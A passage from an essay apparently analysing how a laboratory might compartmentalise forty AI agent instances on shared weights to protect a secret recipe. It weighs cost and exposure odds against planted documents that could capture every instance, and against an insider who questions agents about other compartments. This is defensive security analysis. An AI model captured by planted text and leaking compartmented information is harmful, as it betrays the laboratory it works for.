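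Real captures are correlated, which weakens the reply considerably. All forty instances run on the same weights, so a planted document that captures one may capture the rest. If there is a 5% chance of an attack that captures all of them, only the outer defences can bring the risk to the recipe below 5%, however the work is partitioned. But those defences do little about an insider who is cleared for compartment A and questions its agents about the other parts. The most reliable protection against that insider is for compartment A's agents to have no information about those parts.

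The sceptic's strongest objection is cost, which varies widely between measures. Separate stores and archives are cheap. Without a general store, three compartments might each waste four hours on a driver fault that the fourth has already solved, which would cost $264 at the $22 an hour that Anthropic paid for its automated researchers. A frontier laboratory would pay more, because Anthropic's agents experimented on small models. Paired comparisons of whole systems and frequent retests of changing weights are expensive, and for a secret that must be kept for three months, the sceptic is probably right that the money would be better spent on perimeter security.

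The discoveries lost to isolation are also concentrated in one place. If parts B and C have to fit together, the laboratory can merge those two compartments and keep A and D separate. One captured session in the merged group would expose half the recipe. On the same assumptions as before, the chance of exposing the whole recipe would rise from one in 12,000 to about one in 600, still far below 33%. In return, twenty instances could share their work freely on the problem where isolation loses the most discoveries.
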